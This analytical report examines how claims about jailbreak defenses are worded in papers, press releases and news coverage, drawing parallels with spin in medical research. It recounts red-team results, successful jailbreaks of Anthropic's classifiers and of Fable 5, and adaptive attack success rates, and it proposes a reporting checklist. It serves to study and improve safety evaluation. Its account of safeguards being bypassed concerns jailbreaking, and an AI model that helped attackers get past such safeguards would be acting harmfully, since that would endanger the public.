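| CNAS | The same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains |

A stricter definition of a universal jailbreak makes it easier to say truthfully that nobody has found one. A method that unlocked seven of ten kinds of cyberattack would meet the system card's definition and probably the June 12 one, but not the launch post's. But the changes don't consistently favor Anthropic. Its June 12 definition, published when the company was under the most pressure, is easier for an attacker to meet than the launch post's. These documents don't show that anyone changed the definition to hide a jailbreak. Anthropic and its partners are now trying to agree on a standard definition,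 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

By September 2026, the headline claim had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, states that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for that model or for Fable 5. In the card's example, a critical jailbreak must be universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, and the model must give attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that a few experts found and kept secret might not qualify, so it could disprove the old claim without disproving the new one.

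According to the same card, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the testers had relied on requests its policy allows in ten cases, and that the other was permitted defensive work. Four of the sessions still ended with a working exploit, though Anthropic says a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic therefore judged whether its own defense had failed. It published its reasons, and they may be good, but a firm that counted working exploits would have reported four successes.

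## Abstracts and machine-written summaries

Many readers see only a paper's abstract or a summary of it. Medical researchers have tested how spin in abstracts affects readers, and in their main experiment it swayed experts a little. When other researchers gave the same abstracts to language models, the spin swayed the models much more.

### The SPIIN trial

Isabelle Boutron, who led the 2010 study that defined spin, published the SPIIN trial with colleagues in 2014. They chose 30 abstracts that each made a cancer treatment sound beneficial, although the trial had found no significant difference on any primary outcome. The team wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A" in both versions. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians were experienced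 readers who had written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or reviewed French research grants, and they didn't know the study's hypothesis.

The average scores below, on scales from 0 to 10, come from The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.03 |
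| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.029 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | 0.061 |

The benefit rating was the trial's primary outcome. The difference of 0.71 points is about a quarter of the score without spin, or 7% of the whole scale. Its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small. Readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they may have noticed that something was wrong, but they still rated the treatment as more beneficial. They were also more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected their impression, but *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* warns that an exaggerated conclusion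 can anchor how people read the rest of a paper.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one pair of abstracts, about a breast cancer treatment. Patients went a median of 5.4 months before their disease progressed, against 3.4 months on the comparison treatment, but the difference was not significant. The original abstract concludes that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the other. The rewritten version concludes that it was "not more effective" and adds results that the original left out, including similar death rates in the two groups. SPIIN therefore measured the combined effect of favorable wording and missing facts.

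The ASCO Post reported the trial's design backwards. It wrote that the team had rewritten abstracts "to contain spin", but the published abstracts already contained the spin and the team had removed it. Someone who read only the news item could conclude that the researchers had invented the misleading sentences.

There is little evidence about how spin affects real decisions. Chiu and colleagues found that only two of their 35 reports examined spin's effect on readers, and only one of those looked at actual decisions. That report compared articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration. In three cases, an article put spin on a trial that the agency judged questionable or negative.

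Adding a general warning to an abstract may not help much. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, 300 clinicians read abstracts with or without a limitations section. Their confidence in the results averaged 4.4 out of 10 with it and 4.6 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two experiments used different kinds of abstract, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that authors should correct a misleading sentence instead of adding a caveat after it.

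### How AI papers phrase their claims

*RIGOURATE* comes closest to a test for spin in AI papers, because it compares each claim with evidence from the same paper. It uses 872 papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. Eight AI models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, searched the rest of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures, and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Adding the paper's peer reviews as context raised the average score by only 0.028. *RIGOURATE* then trains smaller models to predict the scores.

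In one example, two claims rested on the same evidence and differed only in wording. A claim to "formally prove" a pattern that the researchers had only observed scored 0.85, while a more cautious version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

Two people with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims to check the automated scores, and their agreement with those scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The paper doesn't report what share of claims was overstated, and it has no separate figures for safety research. Its sample would be a poor basis for estimating that share because the developers kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

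This method would probably catch a defense team that wrote "secure" after trying a few static attacks. It is less suited to finding omissions. The models search for passages that support a claim, so they could miss an appendix in which an adaptive attack succeeds. They also score only the written text, so leaving over-refusal out of an abstract wouldn't raise its score.

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate bold writing from strong results. They sampled 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, imitating writers who ranged from an overly cautious statistician to famous AI researchers. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each imitation and chose the one with the stronger claims. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry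 model, converts these contests into scores:

P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

An abstract's score is the logarithm of its strength, π. An abstract that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The majority of human raters agreed with GPT-4o in 88.4% of 69 test comparisons.

Average scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. After adjustment for reviewers' ratings, year and subfield, each extra point was associated with about 25 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. The scores had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings. If these associations are causal, an author can gain attention from a bold abstract without getting lower ratings from reviewers.

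Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract that the rise after 2023 was "largely driven by" AI writing tools. For papers from 2024 and 2025, they estimate that AI wrote 9.0% of the text in the mildest tenth of abstracts and 20.9% in the boldest tenth. They also checked that their detector doesn't mistake bold human writing for AI writing. But this is a correlation, and authors who like bold abstracts may also be quicker to adopt AI tools. In their results section, Qiu and colleagues write more cautiously that the rise is "more consistent with" wider use of AI than with an independent change in authors' behavior. Causal wording like "largely driven by" was the most common form of spin that Lazarus and colleagues found in medical abstracts.

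The closest figure for safety research is the average score for 589 papers on fairness, safety, privacy and interpretability, which was lower than the scores for applied fields such as computer vision and higher than those for more theoretical fields. Even a score for defense papers alone would measure only how bold their wording was compared with other ways of describing the same results, not whether their claims went beyond those results.

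*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how often abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the tested models. It covers 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models in medicine, coding, law and other fields. A language model classified the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected for its errors using 231 papers that they had coded themselves. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% a year.

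These conclusions often come from tests of old models. On a capability index from the research organization Epoch AI, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by less than that, and the papers' lag is roughly 30% larger. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor include both figures in their abstract, as the coding scheme for defense abstracts would require.

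A defense team makes the same kind of generalization when it tests a filter on Llama 2 and Vicuna and writes that the filter "protects language models". But *Frontier Lag* has no category for safety research, so its 52.5% figure is not an estimate for defense papers. A general conclusion may still be correct. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models, and they point out that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth".

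Nobody appears to have published an audit of spin in the abstracts of jailbreak defense papers, so the share that contain it is unknown. Gringras and Salahshoor name *Safetywashing*, a 2024 audit by the Center for AI Safety, as the closest model for their own method, but it deals with safety benchmarks. The abstracts for Spotlighting, RPO and Circuit Breakers contain spin, but they don't show how common it is because Nasr and colleagues didn't choose their 12 defenses at random. An auditor could estimate the share to within ten percentage points from a random sample of about 100 defense abstracts.

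### Language models as readers

People increasingly ask chatbots what a paper found, and a chatbot may have access only to the abstract if the full text is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) investigated whether this could make chatbots' answers too confident. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of 14,149 articles. In six of eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. *Electronics*, probably the closest of the eight to computer science, was one of the six, though only 37% of its sampled articles had ratings for all three sections.

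Thelwall didn't compare the model's ratings with human ones, reasoning that the study was about how a model reads. But the model received the full text of every article, so the study doesn't show what ratings it would have produced from abstracts alone. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* examined 87 trials and found that the abstract's conclusion was stronger than the full text's in only 11 (13%). However, that comparison was between two conclusions, and in Thelwall's data the more cautious claims were in the discussion.

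To test how spin affects language models, Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 models and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher with spin than without it, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Spin changed every model's ratings more than it changed the clinicians'. For example, GPT-4o Mini scored one cervical screening method 7 with spin and 3 without.

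Part of this gap may have causes other than gullibility. The rewritten abstracts state outright that the treatment was no better, so a model that follows the text closely should lower its rating. Clinicians also know a lot about cancer treatment, so their ratings may depend less on the abstract.

Many of the models could recognize spin when asked to look for it. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even for models with over 80% accuracy, spin shifted the treatment ratings more than it did for the clinicians. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment helped most, cutting the average shift to 1.14 points. This worked less well in a second test on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The shift in that test was also smaller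 to begin with, at 1.99 points.

Spin in abstracts also carried over into model-written summaries. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite each abstract for a fifth-grader. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and they rated the benefit 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the source abstract contained spin. These shifts are close to those for the original abstracts, but the team couldn't tell whether summarizing had made the spin worse. No human readers rated the summaries.

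A model summarizing a paper can add an overstatement that the paper avoided, for example by shortening "stopped most static attacks on two open models" to "stops most jailbreaks". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. In a direct comparison with human summaries, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If people overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three times as likely.

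### Whether newer models do better

The 2025 summary study found that newer models tended to generalize more than older ones, but even the newest ones it tested, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well out of date. Yun's models date from 2024 or earlier. The results of both studies may therefore not hold for the models people used in late 2026.

More recently, Liao, Huang and colleagues (*Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, 2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. Another model then recorded what happened to each original claim. The table shows five of the 12 models.

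| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 0.2% |

Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions they checked corrected an overstatement, but most of the added caveats gave a careful reader no new information. The model had seen only one paragraph from each paper, so it must have judged the claims without most of the evidence.

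The caveats that models added depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported caveats than the original text contained. An author who asks a chatbot to polish an overclaiming abstract will therefore probably get a smoother version with the same claims. When the request mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, even GPT-4o added caveats. AI reviewers gave these more defensive versions higher scores, but people in a small study found them harder to read.

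In another test, the models wrote paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, which is closer to writing an abstract. GPT-6 Astra again added more unsupported caveats than the other models, which added few. Liao and colleagues counted needless caution, so the test doesn't show how often the models overstated the results.

### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns about the opposite error, in which researchers imply that the best AI systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman accepts that hype is a serious problem but argues that false pessimism is also harmful.

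One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study that added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system in that study scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of the test. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 and 77, but researchers kept citing the 2017 study as evidence about current systems. Papers that analyze a system's weaknesses also tend to appear long after the system does. Bowman sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference and found none that studied a model released after summer 2019.

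Authors who report failures don't seem to choose especially old models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers with negative and positive conclusions about AI and found no clear difference in how far the tested models lagged behind the frontier. The estimated difference was −0.29 points (interval −0.79 to 0.20).

A writer would make the same mistake about defenses by citing the 2025 re-test of 12 defenses as proof that nothing works. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, and SecPO has since done much better against the same search attack. Theoretical results can be misread in a similar way. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) describes limits on one class of prompt injection defenses, which wrap around a model and try to preserve its usefulness. It warns that readers could wrongly conclude that defending language models is futile.

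Bowman also criticizes test sets made up of examples that a particular system got wrong. That system will score zero on them however good it is, because the testers discarded everything it got right. Similarly, someone could collect 50 prompts that got past a filter, test the filter on those prompts and report that it stopped none of them.

This objection doesn't apply to a properly reported adaptive attack, because the testers also count the tasks on which the attack fails. The 71% success rate against PIGuard, for instance, indicates what a strong attacker with hundreds of tries can do. A writer would underclaim only by presenting it as the share of everyday attacks that get through, which could be far lower.

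Some researchers may stress a system's weaknesses to discourage people from using it. Bowman argues that this can easily backfire, because operators who can see that a system works for them will stop trusting researchers who call it useless, and may then ignore accurate warnings about harm. Similarly, a company whose filter blocks copied jailbreaks every day has little reason to listen to a researcher who has called the filter worthless, even when that researcher correctly warns that a skilled attacker can get past it.

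## Press releases and news coverage

Medical results reach the public by much the same route as results on jailbreak defenses. Researchers have measured where exaggeration enters on the medical route and have run experiments on how exaggerated news affects readers.

### From the paper to the news

*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 press releases about randomized trials and the papers behind them. It found spin in the conclusions of 28 abstracts (40%) and in 33 press releases (47%). Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for papers with spin in the abstract's conclusion, but in only 7 of the other 42. It made no difference whether a press officer had written the release.

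The team also found a news story for 41 of the trials. For these trials, spin appeared in 17 of the abstracts, 19 of the press releases and 21 of the news stories. Journalists therefore added little spin, but every press release that contained spin led to a news story that did too.

Different pairs of assessors then judged each treatment from the full paper, the press release or the news story. They considered 54% of the treatments beneficial when they read the papers and 79% when they read the press releases. The press release led them to overrate the treatment in 19 of the 70 cases and to underrate it in three.

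In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the published papers and with 668 news stories. They looked for stronger advice than the paper gave, stronger causal claims about correlations, and unsupported conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They counted only exaggeration that went beyond the paper, so they did not measure overclaiming in the papers themselves.

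| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the press release did | News stories that exaggerated, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that press releases cause exaggeration in the news. A surprising result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Copying probably explains much of the pattern, since journalists work from press releases and often repeated their spin. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly vary the wording of press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that press releases overstated causes less often after Sumner's study came out, but notes that natural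 fluctuation could also explain the change.

Sumner and colleagues found no clear sign that exaggeration in press releases wins more news coverage. News outlets covered 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower to 22 higher, so exaggeration could still help. Caveats didn't appear to put journalists off. News outlets covered 69% of press releases that included a caveat about a causal claim and 51% of those that didn't.

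### How spin in the news affects readers

Experiments have tested how spin in news stories affects readers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) chose 30 news stories about drug studies that contained spin and had attracted attention in the press or on social media, then rewrote each without the spin. In three trials, 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers each read one story, with or without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

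| Kind of study in the news story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Readers were assigned a version at random, so the text caused the difference in ratings. But besides removing spin, the team added cautions to every story, such as a sentence explaining that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. They also deliberately picked stories with a lot of spin, so the effect may be smaller for a typical story. Only about 1% of the 80,763 people they invited took part, and the trials measured opinions, not decisions.

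These differences are two to three times as large as the 0.71-point change that spin in abstracts caused in clinicians' ratings in the SPIIN trial. Boutron and colleagues suggest this is because clinicians have more experience interpreting research, and abstracts contain more data and less spin than news stories.

None of these studies covers news about AI. Their findings imply that journalists will probably repeat an exaggeration in an AI company's announcement and that some readers will probably believe it, but they can't show how often this happens.

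### Ten stories about one announcement

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic announced its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block content about chemical and other weapons. Ten news reports illustrate how the press presented the classifiers. The reports are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common any fault is.

Four of the headlines were about the public demo: BGR's *Anthropic dares you to try to jailbreak Claude AI* (2025), Techzine's *Anthropic challenges users to jailbreak AI model*, ETCentric's *Anthropic Will Award Cash for Jailbreaking AI Defense System* and heise online's *Anthropic: users to put jailbreak protection for AI chatbot to the test*. They don't exaggerate the protection, because they make no claim about how well it works. But heise online wrote in its article that the filters should stop most requests that break the terms of use, a much broader category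 than the weapons topics Anthropic had tested.

Two other headlines described the method's purpose. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* republished a story from MIT Technology Review. Slashdot's *Anthropic Makes 'Jailbreak' Advance To Stop AI Models Producing Harmful Results* quoted the start of a Financial Times story.

VentureBeat's headline repeated Anthropic's claim that its method "blocks 95% of jailbreaks", and TechRadar, in *Anthropic has a new security system*, reported the company's claim that it could stop "almost all" of them. Both are close to Anthropic's statement that over 95% of attempts had failed. MSPoweruser's headline, *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, went further than the company did. Anthropic said in its announcement that it still planned to improve the filters before adding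 them to its products, so the Claude that customers used was as easy to jailbreak as before.

The Decoder (2025) published the tenth report as an ordinary story about the announcement. Its editors later added an update at the top saying that someone had beaten the demo. The table compares this story with those from VentureBeat and TechRadar.

| | VentureBeat | TechRadar | The Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
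| Main claim | The method blocks 95% of jailbreaks | The system can stop almost all jailbreaks | Someone got past all the protections within six days |
| Success rate without the filters | 86% | Not given | 86% |
| Added refusals and computing | Given | Given | Given |
| Artificial test prompts | Mentioned, but confused with training data | Not mentioned | Mentioned only as "automated tests" |
| Named outside expert | None | None | None |
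| Later break | Not reported | Not reported | First success reported, but not the universal jailbreak |

MSPoweruser and ETCentric also gave both success rates, so readers of at least four of the ten reports could work out the size of the improvement. ETCentric noted that MIT Technology Review had quoted Alex Robey, an outside researcher who studies jailbreaks.

Some of the faults are plain errors. TechRadar reported "an 81.6% reduction in successful jailbreaks", but the success rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 94.9%. The mistake made the filters look weaker than they were. It also didn't fit the headline's claim that the system stops "almost all" jailbreaks, since an 81.6% reduction would leave almost a fifth of the successful ones.

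VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic had used the 10,000 artificial jailbreaks to train the filters, but Anthropic had used them to test the filters. If VentureBeat had been right, the test would have been nearly worthless, because the filters would have been trained on the same prompts. The story also confused the prototype that people had attacked for two months with the improved version that produced the 4.4% figure. The paper's abstract has a similar problem, so the journalist may have got the confusion from there.

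The Decoder's update was accurate when it appeared. It quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic, who wrote on February 9 that one participant had passed all eight levels but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic confirmed a universal jailbreak. Someone who finds VentureBeat's report today will still read that nobody had broken the system by Anthropic's definition.

Mrinank Sharma, the leader of Anthropic's safeguards research team, had been more cautious than most of the headlines. Communications of the ACM reports that he told MIT Technology Review the team wasn't calling the system bulletproof, and that what mattered was how much effort a jailbreak would take. MSPoweruser's headline was otherwise wrong about the product, but its word "easily" fits his description better than "almost all" does.

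### A 99% cut in extracted reasoning

In October 2026, Anthropic reported progress in defending Claude against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another company's model to copy its abilities. Copiers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The defense protects Claude from copying but doesn't block harmful answers, so its results don't measure whether Claude has become harder to jailbreak. Anthropic sees an indirect connection between copying and harmful answers, because it believes that companies release copied models without equally strong safeguards.

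Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, put the reduction in harvested data at "up to 99%" in the headline. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) more cautiously cites "early evidence" of a fall of "around 90 to 99 percent". The headline omitted the lower figure and the word "early". A 90% reduction leaves copiers with ten times as much data as a 99% reduction does.

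Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) also put the best case in its headline, but expressed it as a hundredfold reduction, which may sound more impressive than 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gave the whole range in its first sentence.

Even the full range is easy to misread as an attack success rate. It comes from Anthropic's estimates of how much reasoning text distillers had extracted before and after it introduced the defenses. Radar Digital explains that the estimate covers only distillers Anthropic had identified and that nobody outside the company had measured it. If some distillers switched to methods Anthropic can't detect, the estimate would fall even though they were still taking data. Some may also have moved to another company's model,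 which would help Anthropic without reducing copying overall.

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic trained one imitation model on Claude's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark and the second 71.8%. Full reasoning helped, but a copier could still build a capable model without it, so a 99% cut in extracted reasoning doesn't make copying 99% less effective.

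Radar Digital's article is much more careful than its headline. It reports that Anthropic admitted that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker had yet tested the full set of defenses, and that the company didn't know how long the results would last. It also reports that Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%, but that legitimate customers may have to pay for requests the filters wrongly block.

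OpenAI reported a similar defense in a form that is easier to interpret. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning in an internal red-teaming test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can calculate both the absolute reduction of 53.8 points and the relative reduction of 99.6%. But the test compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one defense. It also can't show whether OpenAI did better than Anthropic, because OpenAI measured attack success in a test, while Anthropic estimated losses on its live service.

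### When one break becomes "jailbroken"

Journalists can also exaggerate a failure. Amazon researchers found a way past a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5 within three days of the model's launch, so the title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) is defensible if any such bypass counts as a jailbreak. But a reader could easily take "jailbroken" to mean that the safeguards no longer worked at all. Anthropic, which has an interest in making the distinction, points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehavior, while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs.

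SecurityWeek handled a separate claim about the same model better. Its headline, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, made clear that the hacker's claim was contested. If SecurityWeek had written in the headline that the hacker had broken the model's guardrails, it would have treated the claim as proven on the basis of some screenshots.

A single demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it works, how many other requests it unlocks or whether the answers were useful. If the attack produced a working exploit, the reporter mainly needs evidence about that exploit, and a count of harmless answers from the same trick would add little.

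The Decoder's 2025 update had the same problem on a smaller scale. It opened with the claim that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms designed to protect Anthropic's AI model". The participant had passed eight questions about chemical weapons in a demo that favored attackers. The result still mattered because Anthropic had built the filters to block such questions.

Relative figures can exaggerate weakness as easily as strength. TechRadar ran the headline *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. Like "blocks 95% of jailbreaks", it doesn't give the baseline rate.

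### What a careful story would contain

A careful story about the 2025 filters could have begun like this:

"Anthropic has built filters that cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% in its own test. The filters are not yet part of its products. They caused about four extra refusals per 1,000 conversations and added 24% to computing costs. An earlier version withstood two months of attacks by 183 people but refused too many harmless requests. The public can attack the new version until February 10."

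Nearly all of this information was in the announcement, so including it would have taken little extra reporting. A journalist with more time could have asked an independent expert whether the artificial prompts resembled real attacks, and updated the story when the demo ended. To cover a claim that someone broke a defense, a reporter would need to find out what the attacker asked for, how many tries it took, whether anyone else had reproduced the result, and whether the answer was already available elsewhere.

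Journalists work under constraints that make careful coverage difficult. Sumner and colleagues note that employers increasingly expect them to write more in less time, which makes them more dependent on press releases. A reporter can't repeat a test of 10,000 prompts before a deadline. Developers often have good reason to withhold the successful jailbreaks and harmful answers that an outsider would need to check a claim, and many of the best-qualified experts work for competitors. Editors may also write the headline, with room for only a dozen words.

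Health journalists have covered clinical trials for decades and still struggle with similar problems. Boutron and colleagues cite a large review by HealthNewsReview.org that found two-thirds of stories failed to adequately discuss costs or to quantify benefits and harms. Boutron and colleagues don't blame only journalists, because researchers, journals and institutions also compete for attention.

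Companies can make accurate reporting easier. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a study of a German medical news site, cites earlier evidence that newspapers mention harms, absolute numbers and limitations more often when the press release does. This evidence is also correlational, and reporters may still omit limitations that a company discloses. Anthropic's 2025 announcement disclosed the prototype's over-refusal, which The Decoder reported but VentureBeat left out.

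## Reporting standards that would make claims comparable

Journalists can report a defense accurately only if its developers publish the necessary numbers. Medical journals have spent thirty years trying to get the equivalent numbers from researchers, mainly through trial registration and a checklist of facts that every trial report should contain. The checklist seems to have made reports more complete, but spin is still common.

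### Registration and checklists in medicine

Registration lets readers see that authors have changed their primary outcome, but it doesn't stop authors from describing a failed outcome favorably. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, screened 1,248 articles on allergy and immunology and kept 66 abstracts of registered trials that had found no significant difference on the primary outcome. Spin appeared in 35 of these abstracts (53%), a typical rate for trials that missed their primary outcome. The study had no unregistered trials for comparison, so registration may still have reduced spin somewhat.

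The checklist, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), lists the minimum that a report of a randomized trial should include and comes with a diagram for showing how patients moved through the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes the principle behind it: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". CONSORT was first published in 1996 and updated in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version is in Hopewell, Chan and colleagues' *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), whose authors include Isabelle Boutron.

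Many journals endorse the CONSORT checklist for trial reports, but few make much effort to enforce it. Turner (2015), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, concluded that reports are more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT, but still not complete enough. Turner also found that journals don't tell authors clearly what endorsement requires. This evidence comes from comparing journals, so part of the difference may be because better journals are more likely to endorse CONSORT.

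An extension of CONSORT covers abstracts, but authors follow it unevenly. In *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine*, a random sample of 400 abstracts from leading dental journals had a median adherence of 43.3%. *Assessing the reporting quality of adult neuro-oncology protocols, abstracts, and trials* reports an average adherence of 75.3% for 36 abstracts about brain tumor trials. All 36 gave the primary outcome and the effect size, but only 14 gave details of the trial's registration. *Reporting Quality of the Abstracts for Randomized Controlled Trials in Pediatric Dentistry* found that only 4% of 200 abstracts reported harms adequately. Abstracts about jailbreak defenses will probably omit over-refusal in the same way unless someone requires authors to report it.

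Even a complete abstract can end with a misleading conclusion. In a randomized trial published in 2021, Ghannad, Yang and colleagues tested an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the conclusions of biomedical abstracts and found no significant effect. This result doesn't prove that the intervention is useless, but it gives conference organizers little reason to hope that a similar one would be enough.

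Peer reviewers are not a reliable safeguard against spin. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed it in nearly 80% of cases, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add some. Editors at the leading journals may do better. HealthDay describes a comparison of submitted and published abstracts. In five top medical journals, 72.1% of 229 abstracts improved in at least one respect, compared with 48.3% of 267 abstracts in other journals. Conclusions improved in 48% of abstracts in the top journals and 27% in the others. The top journals may attract authors who are more willing to revise, but the result is consistent with close editing being helpful.

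### A minimum list for defense reports

A reporting checklist for jailbreak defenses should be short, because authors skip much of a long one. It should also require numbers that let readers spot an exaggerated conclusion in the same abstract. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* recommends that authors with limited space prioritize the primary outcome, giving the result in each group and the estimated effect size. For a defense, the two groups are the model with the defense and the model without it.

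| Item | Minimum to report | Distortion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Success criterion and judge | What counts as a success, who or what decided, and how often the judge agreed with people | A lenient or confused judge creates an improvement that isn't real |
| 2. Both rates, with counts | Successes and total requests, with and without the defense | "95% fewer" could mean a fall from 40% to 2% or from 2% to 0.1% |
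| 3. Attempt budget | Tries allowed per request, the same with and without the defense | A defense looks strong because attackers had to stop early |
| 4. Attacks tuned to the defense | Whether attackers adapted to the defense, and their success rate if they did | Success against old attacks passes for robustness |
| 5. Attacker's knowledge | What attackers knew about the defense and could see of its decisions | Protection depends on a secret that real attackers may learn |
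| 6. Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests refused, with and without the defense | A filter that blocks nearly everything looks excellent |
| 7. Result over repeated tries | Success rates after one try and after the whole budget | A low rate for one try hides the risk from a persistent attacker |
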